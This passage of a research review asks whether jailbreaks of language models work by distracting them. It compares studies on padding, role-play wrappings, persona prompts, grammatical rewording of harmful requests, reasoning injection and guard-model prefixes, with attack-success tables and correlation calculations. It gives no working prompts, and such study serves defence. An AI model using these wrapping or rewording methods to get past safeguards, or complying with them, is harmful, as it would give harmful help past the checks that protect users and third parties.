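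In the other experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the text. They cut 200 long documents into paragraphs, ranked the paragraphs by relevance and built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. Dilution fits the Llama result, but if it were also the cause in GPT-4o, those models should have kept becoming less safe.

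### One short exchange before a request

Even short irrelevant text can affect refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that has just refused a large request becomes more willing to grant a smaller one, as people often do. Four Anthropic models became more willing, while several other models became less willing. The two control conditions are more useful for studying distraction. In these, before the smaller request, the model either answered a harmless factual question or refused a large request on an unrelated topic.

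The requests that followed were 60 opinion questions that models sometimes decline, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The table shows the percentage of these questions each model answered when asked directly, and how many percentage points that changed after each kind of opening exchange.

| Model | Answered when asked directly (%) | Change after a harmless question | Change after an unrelated refusal |
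|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | −18.5 | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | −6.2 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | −15.6 | −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | −29.5 | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | −17.8 | −23.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | −34.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | −24.0 | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | −10.5 | −11.8 |

The harmless question made every model less willing to answer. If extra text worked mainly by drawing attention away from whatever triggers a refusal, the models should have become more willing. The unrelated refusal also made most models less willing, but it made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing, so even models from one developer can react to the same added text in opposite ways.

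These results are weak evidence of how models handle dangerous requests, because a model's opinion of an advertising agency harms nobody, and a model that declines to give one is arguably over-refusing. Jordan also tried the opening exchanges on borderline requests from public test sets, most of which ask for something usable, such as instructions or code. The harmless question no longer made models less willing to answer these requests, but the unrelated refusal generally still did. The harmless question was also on the same topic as the request that followed, so it was not entirely irrelevant. Jordan did not test an unrelated harmless question, which would have been a cleaner comparison.

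### Why the direction differs between studies

Padding alone seldom gets the recent models in these tests to help with harmful requests. Hadeliya and colleagues report that long padding had opposite effects on refusals in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, but both models completed less of the harmful tasks with it than without it. Padding mainly made both models less capable, so researchers who count only refusals could wrongly conclude that it made one safer and the other more dangerous.

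The effect of padding may also depend on how often a model refuses without it. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of the harmful tasks without padding, so its rate could not fall much, while Grok 4 Fast refused 80 percent, so its rate could fall much further than it could rise. If padding makes refusal decisions more erratic, low rates should tend to rise and high ones to fall. This is a guess, and GPT-5 does not fit it, because its refusal rate stayed very high with padding.

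Models also refuse less often when they have tools, even without padding. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same AgentHarm requests with and without tools. Showing the models the tools but still asking them to answer in words lowered refusal by 6 to 39 percentage points. Telling them to use the tools lowered it by 16 to 84 points compared with ordinary conversation. A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little effect when no tools were provided. The tools are relevant to the requests, since they include the ones needed for the harmful task, so this experiment doesn't test irrelevant text. But it does mean that refusal was already weaker in the agents Hadeliya and colleagues tested than in the chat models Fu and colleagues tested, which may be one reason Hadeliya and colleagues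 saw larger swings.

Smaller and older models seem more vulnerable to meaningless text. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found that blank filler tokens, which software normally hides from the model, could weaken refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. This result and the steady decline that Lu and colleagues saw in the Llama models make distraction a more plausible cause of jailbreaks in that family than in GPT-5 or the Claude models.

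Some studies combine padding with other changes to the prompt. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, report that long filler, even when meaningless, raised harmful compliance in Llama and Qwen models, but they combined the filler with an instruction that gave the model a role. Padding might therefore do more to strengthen the effect of the role instruction than it does by itself. To find out, researchers would have to test the role and the filler separately and together, and compare the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects.

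## Experiments with role-play and nested requests

Unlike padding, role-play and nested requests give the model instructions. If they work by distracting the model, irrelevant text that reduces its accuracy by the same amount should jailbreak it about as well. If they work because the model follows the instructions, their effect should depend on what the instructions say, and the model should still carry out the request competently. Most of the evidence favours the second account, though nobody seems to have run the experiment that would best distinguish the two.

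### The parts of a role-play prompt

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each of their four role-play wrappings into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions for the answer. They put every combination of these parts around 457 harmful requests. The scenario and instructions without the persona are close to pure nesting, since they place the request inside a document the model has to write. The table gives average percentages for three small open-weight models from 2024. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of non-refusals that gave harmful help.

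| Parts of the wrapping | Refused | Harmful help | Neither | Harmful help among non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 13.9 | 8.1 | 63 |
| Persona | 73.3 | 17.7 | 9.0 | 66 |
| Scenario | 64.0 | 19.3 | 16.7 | 54 |
| Instructions | 64.6 | 26.4 | 9.0 | 75 |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6 | 50.5 | 25.8 | 66 |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3 | 50.9 | 8.8 | 85 |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7 | 65.8 | 10.5 | 86 |
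| All three | 4.4 | 80.2 | 15.4 | 84 |

Used separately, the persona raised the rate of harmful help by about 4 percentage points, the scenario by 5 and the instructions by 12.5. These add up to about 22 points, but using all three together raised the rate by 66. Nesting without a persona produced harmful help 65.8 percent of the time, so the persona was not the main cause.

The separate effects of the parts add up to far less than their combined effect. The two would roughly match if each part simply drew some attention away from the request and refusal weakened in proportion. However, the same gap could appear if refusal held until the wrapping reached a certain length and then dropped sharply. Chowdhury and colleagues report no condition with irrelevant text of the same length, so their results can't rule out this explanation.

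The last column, the share of non-refusals that give harmful help, is relevant to the selectivity problem. If distraction damaged refusal and competence alike, this share should fall, but with the full wrapping it rose from 63 to 84 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the requests that models answer without any wrapping may be milder and so offer less scope for harmful help, and because some of the instructions ask for detail.

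Results on harmless requests look worse for the models. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless counterparts of the harmful requests, placed inside one wrapping's scenario and instructions. An automated judge rated only 14.3 percent of the answers useful and 57.4 percent repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. This could be distraction, but the judge saw the original request without the wrapping, so it may have marked answers as irrelevant because they followed the wrapping's instructions. The judge also found harmful help in 31.4 percent of the answers to these harmless requests. The wrapping's instructions call for an account of an attack, and a model that follows them closely may invent one. That model would be failing to ignore the wrapping because it followed the instructions too faithfully, rather than because it lost track of them.

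*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) isolates the effect of an instruction more cleanly, though it doesn't test jailbreaks. The researchers put harmful snippets in a prompt and measured how often the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to other questions. With financial snippets and neutral framing, it never did. When they told the model to imitate the same snippets, the rate rose to 66.4 percent. In two other domains, the rate rose from 1.6 to 53.9 percent and from 0.8 to 32.8 percent.

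### One persona, opposite effects

A persona can also affect jailbreaks when it is not part of the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models short system prompts, each describing a persona based on one of the "Big Five" personality traits. They used three automated techniques to create jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests with no persona in place, then ran the same jailbreaks under each persona. None of the models complied with the plain harmful requests under any persona. The table shows attack success, in percent, for one of the techniques.

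| Model | No persona | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 96 | 90 | 94 | 96 | 92 |

The neurotic persona raised attack success from 2 to 44 percent on Llama-2-7B but lowered it from 90 to 72 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. A persona's effect depended as much on the technique as on the model. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious persona raised attack success by 56 percentage points with this technique but changed it by at most 2 points with the other two.

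These personalities have no bearing on whether a model should help with a crime, so they count as irrelevant text. If distractibility were a single trait, irrelevant text would weaken refusal more in more distractible models. A single trait doesn't explain why the same text strengthens refusal in one model and weakens it in another. Researchers would at least have to measure distractibility with many distractors and average the results, and even the average might predict little about a particular jailbreak.

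Some of the pattern may come from the starting rates, as with refusals under padding, because a rate of 2 percent has little room to fall and one of 90 percent has little room to rise. But Llama-2-13B started at 14 percent, and its rate moved in both directions. Its success rate also didn't rise with the amount of added text. The shortest persona, openness at 47 words, raised it to 38 percent, while the longest, agreeableness at 105 words, lowered it to 6 percent.

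Park and colleagues tested how much exact wording mattered by running ten paraphrases of each persona on Llama-2-13B. The personas kept the same order, with attack success highest for openness and lowest for agreeableness, and the choice of trait accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in attack success. Meaning therefore had a consistent effect within one pairing of model and technique. But for every persona, the paraphrases were more harmful on average than the original. The original agreeable persona lowered attack success below the 14 percent baseline, but its paraphrases averaged 18.4 percent.

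The researchers also tested 15 ordinary role prompts that users had shared online, such as tutor, data analyst and engineer roles, each 50 to 136 words long. On Llama-2-13B, attack success ranged from 4 to 64 percent depending on the role. On Llama-2-7B, every role raised it above the 2 percent baseline, to between 10 and 86 percent. The rankings of the 15 roles by attack success on the two models have a correlation of about zero. For example, a philosophy tutor role gave the highest rate on Llama-2-13B but one of the lowest on Llama-2-7B.

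The largest effects are the least general. When Park and colleagues repeated the persona test with two other sets of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B never complied under any persona. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the effects in current models.

A role can also make a model safer. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowing-but-Doing* that role-play with a benign persona improved safety behaviour. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that gives the model a social role, such as mother or judge. It reports that DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts fell from 81.4 to 3.6 percent, although the method also has critics with assigned roles revise the answers. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more requests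 when the prompt invoked a lawyer or a supreme court. Rewording these claims at the same length and in the same style did not remove the effect, so the claim of authority seems to matter more than its phrasing.

A model's training still affects how it plays a role. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portray villains less faithfully than good characters, especially villains who are deceitful or manipulative. *RoleCDE* (2026) reports that role-playing agents tend to keep to their trained values when these conflict with the role's values. A role appears to be one instruction among several, with an effect that depends on the behavior it calls for and the other instructions or values it conflicts with.

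### How well a model works while jailbroken

Following a role should leave a model's ability largely intact, while distraction should reduce it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss by putting 28 jailbreaks around harmless questions from five multiple-choice biology and science tests. For each jailbreak they calculated

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

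Across all the jailbreaks and tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6, set to think as long as possible before answering, lost an average of 7.7 percent. The table gives percent accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the test that needs the most reasoning, and the biology part of WMDP, the test that needs the least.

| Model | GPQA, plain | GPQA, jailbroken | WMDP, plain | WMDP, jailbroken |
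|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 82.2 | 55.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2 | 51.4 | 85.5 | 73.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 86.4 | 77.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9 | 70.9 | 88.7 | 83.5 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

These averages overstate how much role-play lowers performance, because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encode the question and the model has to decode it first. The other nine use techniques such as role-play, injected instructions and appended strings. The performance loss from these nine fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and generally stayed in single digits for the more capable models, although one that included a persona still lowered performance by 10 to 14 percent. Zhu and colleagues don't give a separate average for role-play.

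Capable models still answer difficult questions correctly inside these wrappings, so the wrappings cannot work by heavily distracting them from the task. Mild distraction could still explain the effect if refusal is much easier to disrupt than the ability to answer.

The study also gives some evidence that jailbreaks distract models. Jailbreaks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 overall and 0.72 among the nine that don't encode the question. Losses were larger on tests that need more reasoning, and they averaged 40 percent in preliminary agent tests, where a version of Opus 4.6 worked through biology tasks with tools. Longer wrappings therefore seem to distract models somewhat, even if that is not what makes the models comply.

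One jailbreak targets the guard model that screens the conversation by adding an automatically optimised prefix. It reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only 2 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prefix misleads the guard model while Claude ignores it and answers the question. If so, this jailbreak works partly because Claude is good at ignoring irrelevant text.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much ability a model lost separately from whether the jailbreak worked, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current guard models. A wrapping that leaves ability intact might also leave refusal intact. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that role-play removes refusal in small models, and Zhu and colleagues showed that such wrappings reduce larger models' accuracy only slightly. A full test of whether a wrapping removes refusal but preserves ability would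 measure both with the same wrapping on the same model.

### Rewording without adding anything

Refusal can also fail when the prompt contains no extra text. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful requests, originally phrased as commands, in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions, while keeping the meaning. They gave each version to 16 open-weight models ten times and counted a success if at least one of the ten answers was harmful. From commands to the least protected form, the success rate rose by 15 percentage points in the most resistant model and 71 in the least resistant.

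The change is strictly irrelevant, because grammar doesn't affect whether a request is harmful, but it gives the model no distractor to ignore. The models also seemed to detect harm equally well in every grammatical form. A simple classifier trained on their internal states distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 70 percent accuracy in each.

To find out why refusal changed, Klerings and colleagues searched the internal states of Gemma-2-2B for features that respond to grammar and influence refusal. They found one that is active for commands. Strengthening it turned every harmful answer to a reworded request into a refusal, whereas strengthening random features did so only 18 percent of the time. Weakening it had much less effect. Of 100 harmful commands that the model had refused, it stopped refusing 23 and gave harmful help with only 8. Making a request sound less like a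 command can therefore weaken refusal, but the model usually still refuses because it detects harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) similarly found that refusal depends on alarming words, but more strongly on actual harm.

The gap between grammatical forms probably comes from the training data. In three public collections used to train chat models, between 59 and 87 percent of the prompts end in a command, depending on the collection and training stage. Klerings and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B twice, once with safety examples phrased only as commands and once with similar examples in varied grammar. With the varied examples, the jailbreak success rate for the worst grammatical form was 8 percent, down from 85 with commands only. The rate for commands rose from 0 to 23 percent, perhaps because the varied set contained fewer of them. This is mismatched generalisation, in which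 refusal fails on prompts unlike those in the safety training. Training models to start refusing partway through a harmful answer, which Qi and colleagues found useful against other jailbreaks, helped little here. On Gemma-2-9B it narrowed the gap between grammatical forms only from 25 to 19 points.

Some of the effect of nesting and role-play may also come from a change in the request's grammar rather than from the text around it. Both often turn a command into something else, such as the subject of a report or a line in a story.

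### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared role-play framing with irrelevant text of the same length, using the same harmful requests. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell how much of role-play's effect comes from its content and how much from its length alone. Comparing results from separate studies is less reliable. Fu and colleagues found that unrelated book text, far longer than a role-play prompt, seldom made models fulfil harmful requests, but they mostly tested newer and larger models than Chowdhury and colleagues did.

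Jordan's experiment with refused requests shows how to build such a control. Each model refused a larger request before receiving a small one. The larger request was either the one paired with the small request or one from another of the 60 items. Both conditions used the same pool of larger requests, so they differed in relevance but hardly in length. All nine models were more willing to answer after refusing the related request than after refusing the unrelated one. This suggests that relevance can matter when the amount of text stays about the same, at least for requests for opinions.

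For role-play, the irrelevant text should also appear in the same position as the wrapping, and the request should keep the same grammatical form in every condition. It would be useful to add a persona with no character traits, such as a bare name. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that two different personas each sharply reduced refusal in simulated psychology experiments, and notes that only a persona without traits could show whether any role would do the same.

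## Whether models that are easily distracted are also easily jailbroken

No published study appears to have set out to test whether more distractible models are easier to jailbreak. Most researchers measure only one of the two traits. For example, Islam and colleagues tested how well sixteen models ignore irrelevant rules, while Maple and colleagues measured jailbreaks in eight models. Two studies measured both traits in the same models, almost as a by-product, but they cover few models. In these studies, whether more distractible models are easier or harder to jailbreak depends on the kind of distractor and how the jailbreak reaches the model.

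### Seven models and three kinds of distractor

*Lost in the Noise* (January 2026) has the more useful data. Its test set, NoisyBench, draws 2,766 questions from eleven existing test sets. Three of these involve answering from retrieved documents, three test reasoning, two simulate customer service with tools, and three test what the researchers call alignment. Seven reasoning models answered the questions on their own and with each of three distractors:

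- random documents
- a random conversation between a user and a chatbot
- misleading text that resembles the question but doesn't change its answer

Most of the distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, and the researchers placed them before the question.

Every model's overall score fell with every distractor. The smallest loss was 8 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with random documents, and the largest was 81 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with misleading text. The second figure is so high in large part because the researchers used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and this model's score on one of the customer-service sets fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary mean of the eleven scores, the loss is 45 percent.

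The alignment results need more careful interpretation because none of the three sets tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. One tests for reliance on social stereotypes, and the other two cover a model's answers about its own nature and survival. All three are multiple-choice, so a model could lose points simply because it was distracted from the question.

The researchers also overstate how much random documents lowered scores on the stereotype test. They write that random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7, but their results table lists both lower scores under misleading text. With random documents, the models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

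The table below gives the average fall, in percentage points, over the three reasoning sets and over the three alignment sets.

| Model | Reasoning, documents | Reasoning, chats | Reasoning, misleading | Alignment, documents | Alignment, chats | Alignment, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 19.4 | 12.3 |
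| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 18.5 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 13.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.4 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 17.8 | 27.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10.2 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 21.9 | 20.5 | 25.6 |

Which model is most easily distracted depends on the kind of distracting text. Qwen3-4B's performance on reasoning fell the most with either kind of random text, while DeepSeek-R1's fell the most with misleading text and the least with random documents.

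### A worked rank correlation

A rank correlation measures whether the models that lose most on reasoning also lose most on alignment. It ranges from −1, where the two measures put the models in opposite orders, to 1, where the orders are the same. *Lost in the Noise* does not report this correlation. The calculation below is new and uses the paper's published scores.

For random documents, the ranks run from 1 for the smallest loss to 7 for the largest, and two models with the same loss each get the average of their ranks.

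| Model | Reasoning rank | Alignment rank | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 19.5. With *n* = 7 models, the correlation is

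ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 19.5) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.65.

The same calculation gives 0.26 for random chats and 0.07 for misleading text. (An exact correction for ties changes these figures by less than 0.01.)

With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and none of the three does. The data for random documents are compatible with anything from a slightly negative correlation to a nearly perfect one. It would also be unfair to cite the correlation of 0.65 without the 0.07 for misleading text, which is also a distractor and usually a stronger one.

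### Four models with both measurements

An appendix to *Lost in the Noise* comes closer to testing whether easily distracted models are also easily jailbroken. The researchers gave four of the seven models harmful requests that automated methods had rewritten as jailbreaks, first without distractors and then with random text added. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused, averaged over two sets.

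| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.3 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0 | 43.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 37.6 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1 | 49.0 | 43.1 |

With misleading text, the refusal rates in the first column closely match the losses on reasoning. gpt-oss-120b lost the least and refused the most jailbreaks, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 lost far more and refused less. The rank correlation between distractibility and failure to refuse is 0.8. With random documents it is only about 0.3, because DeepSeek-R1 was then the least distracted of the four but still refused few jailbreaks. Four models are too few to settle the question, since even a perfect match between two orderings of four would occur by chance one time in 24.

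The alignment scores are a poor proxy for resistance to jailbreaks. Among these four models, gpt-oss-120b's score fell the most on the alignment sets with random documents, yet it refused by far the most jailbreaks. DeepSeek-R1's score fell the least, and it refused fewer than half as many. The rank correlation between alignment loss and failure to refuse is −0.8, so the correlation of 0.65 for all seven models is weak evidence about jailbreaks, even if it is real.

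The other two columns don't fit the distraction explanation well. If wrapping works by distracting the model, more distraction should lower refusals further, but refusals rose in five of the eight comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, random documents raised them by 11 points. The researchers suspect that distractors make the signs of a jailbreak easier to detect. Alternatively, the random text may have distracted the model from the wrapping's instructions and so weakened their effect.

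The reason doesn't seem to be that the models refuse more in general. The researchers also tested harmless requests that look harmful, and the models refused these about as often as before or less often. But the researchers counted only refusals, so the results don't show how much usable harmful help the models gave.

### Larger models that are easier to distract

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* is the second study to measure both distractibility and vulnerability to jailbreaks (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They placed the distractor in the model's own reasoning instead of the prompt. For example, a model would start on a mathematics problem with a few sentences about photosynthesis already written as the beginning of its reasoning.

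Surprisingly, the larger models in all three families tested recovered no better than the smaller ones, or recovered worse. In the R1-Distill family, which ranges from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that it had continued the irrelevant line of thought in 28.

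They then put harmful material into the reasoning while the model was working on a harmless question. The smallest model in each family was again the least distracted, and it gave the fewest harmful answers, so distractibility and jailbreaking were linked in this experiment. However, the harmful material was itself the irrelevant thought, so the experiment comes close to measuring the same thing twice.

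When nearly the same jailbreaks arrived in the user's message, the order reversed in the R1-Distill family, and the larger models resisted better. The correlation claim predicts the opposite, because the larger models were more distractible. However, this comparison covers only five models from one family and uses an unusual kind of distractor. *Lost in the Noise* found that larger Qwen3 models generally lost less performance than smaller ones when the distractor was in the prompt. A model's distractibility evidently depends on where the distractor appears, which makes it harder to treat as a single trait.

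Yang and colleagues found that the larger models almost always recognised the irrelevant thoughts as irrelevant when asked directly, yet continued them anyway. Similarly, some role-play prompts remove a model's refusal but leave its harmfulness signal intact. In both cases the model has information that it doesn't act on. This resemblance hints at a connection between the two failures, but Yang and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so the mechanisms may be quite different.

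### General capability as a common cause

Even a strong correlation could come from general capability, since developers of stronger, less distractible models may also do more safety training. This confound is serious because so much of the variation in models' abilities lies along a single dimension. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this dimension using the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, it scored each model by the first principal component, the weighted sum of test results that varies most from model to model. This score accounted for 71 percent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent.

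Ren and colleagues then compared the capability score with results on tests that people cite as evidence of safety or alignment. The score had a rank correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, which grades conversations by how well people would like the answers. That is higher than the average correlation between two capability tests, so a model can look better aligned merely by being more capable.

A partial correlation is the standard way to deal with such a confound. It asks whether two traits still go together among models of equal capability. If *D* is distractibility, *J* is jailbreak success and *C* is capability, it is

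r(*D*, *J* given *C*) = [r(*D*, *J*) − r(*D*, *C*) × r(*J*, *C*)] / √[(1 − r(*D*, *C*)²) × (1 − r(*J*, *C*)²)].

The product in the numerator is the correlation one would expect from capability alone, and the formula subtracts it.

The NoisyBench scores can illustrate the effect, with alignment loss in place of *J* and each model's overall score without distractors as *C*. For random documents, the rank correlation with capability is −0.67 for reasoning loss and −0.86 for alignment loss, so more capable models tended to lose less on both. Capability alone would therefore produce a correlation between the two losses of about 0.67 × 0.86, or 0.57. The observed correlation was 0.65, which falls to only about 0.2 after controlling for capability. With seven models, this partial correlation is no more reliable than the original figure, but it shows how little of the relationship could remain.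 Researchers would need about a hundred models to distinguish a true correlation of 0.2 from zero.

Adjusting for capability can also overcorrect. Ignoring irrelevant text is part of capability, so the adjustment removes some of the differences in distractibility that the study is about. If those differences do affect jailbreaks, the partial correlation will be too low. It also helps to measure capability on separate tests, as Ren and colleagues did. In the illustration above, the tests aren't separate, because each model's overall score includes the results used to calculate its losses.

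More capable models are not always less distractible. In the Qwen3 family, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were almost equally robust in NoisyBench, and *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the 4-billion-parameter model consistently more robust than the 8-billion one. Comparing such models could separate capability from distractibility, if the distractor test is hard enough. The logic test by Islam and colleagues was too easy for this, since most models scored close to the maximum.

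### What a safety score should measure

Safety isn't a single trait either, which complicates the jailbreak side of the correlation. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) ran eight safety tests on 192 models and looked for common factors among the 134 with complete scores. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation between models, and three together explained 77 percent.

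The most important factor here is refusal strictness. Models that did well on one major test of refusing harmful requests also did well on another, with a correlation of 0.89. But these models tended to do worse on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A very strict model could therefore be highly distractible and still have a low attack success rate, because it refuses anything that looks odd. A study of whether distractible models are easier to jailbreak should measure over-refusal and control for it, as with capability.

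Such a study also can't use plain harmful requests in place of jailbreaks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that its safety rankings changed substantially once it included jailbreaks. Llama models that had seemed robust to direct requests complied at least several times as often, while the rate for Claude models sometimes fell. The better measure is the resilience gap, which is the increase in compliance from plain requests to requests wrapped in a jailbreak.

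### Models with the same safety training

Differences in safety training are harder to adjust for than differences in capability, because developers rarely publish the details. Researchers can avoid this problem by training many models and giving them all the same safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 one-billion-parameter models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, but they did not measure distractibility.

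The researchers took three models trained on each of 25 collections of text. The three differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the model's starting values and the order of the text. The researchers then gave each of these 75 models the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time. They sampled 20 answers from each of the resulting 150 models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

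Many of the prompts used one of 91 wrappings, each applied to several harmful requests. Chang and colleagues ranked the wrappings by how well they worked on each model and compared the rankings between models. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers. The last column shows how often the order of two wrappings reversed on a second model when one had beaten the other by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first.

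| What the two models share | Ranking of 91 wrappings | Individual prompts | Leads reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same initial training run | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.2% |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.74 | 0.81 | 25.3% |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.71 | 0.78 | 26.6% |

Two models from the same run had almost identical weaknesses. Models from separate runs on the same text differed considerably, and using different text made them differ only slightly more. The most effective wrapping was the same for both models in 67 percent of pairs from the same run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from separate runs on the same text.

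The 0.71 shows that the same wrappings tend to be strong across models, even models trained on different text. It does not establish a common weakness, because rankings don't measure how vulnerable each model is. Suppose three wrappings succeed 2, 4 and 6 percent of the time on one model and 50, 70 and 90 percent on another. The rankings are identical, although the second model is far easier to jailbreak. The claim that easily distracted models are also easily jailbroken is about that difference in success rates, which a correlation between rankings leaves out.

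A ranking of wrappings that is shared across models doesn't identify the weakness either. The same wrappings should work best on every model whether they work by distracting models or by giving forceful instructions that conflict with refusing. All 150 models also learned to refuse from the same examples, so wrappings that those examples didn't cover would tend to work on all of them. Some of the agreement may also come from differences between the requests, because Chang and colleagues did not apply every wrapping to the same requests.

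To isolate this last effect, they estimated for each model how strong each wrapping was in general and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both. This left each model's particular response to each pairing of wrapping and request. These responses still correlated at 0.95 between models from the same run, but at only 0.42 between separate runs on the same text and 0.37 between models trained on different text. A good part of what makes a jailbreak work is therefore specific to one training run. A general tendency to be distracted would not obviously produce such specific patterns.

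The safety examples had an even larger effect. Chang and colleagues replaced them with examples from other public collections and repeated the safety training on the three models from one text collection. Versions of the same model trained on the old and new examples had a prompt-by-prompt correlation of only 0.56, compared with 0.98 when only the order of the examples changed. The rest of the training stayed the same, so the models' general ability to ignore irrelevant text probably changed little. The result fits mismatched generalisation better than distraction.

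The text a model learned from before safety training affected how often it failed more than which prompts it failed on. The text collection accounted for about 49 percent of the variation in the overall failure rate, the individual run for 32 percent and the order of the safety examples for 19 percent, all with wide margins of error. Something a model learns before safety training evidently affects how easily it is jailbroken. That could be distractibility, but it could also be general ability or familiarity with particular kinds of text.

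These models are very small, and the numbers measure how often they failed to refuse, not how often they gave harmful help. The automated judge also missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 53 percent, while a check against human labels lowered the estimate to 28 percent. The judge's errors don't seem to explain the main pattern, since models from the same run also agreed more closely when the researchers labeled a sample of the answers themselves.

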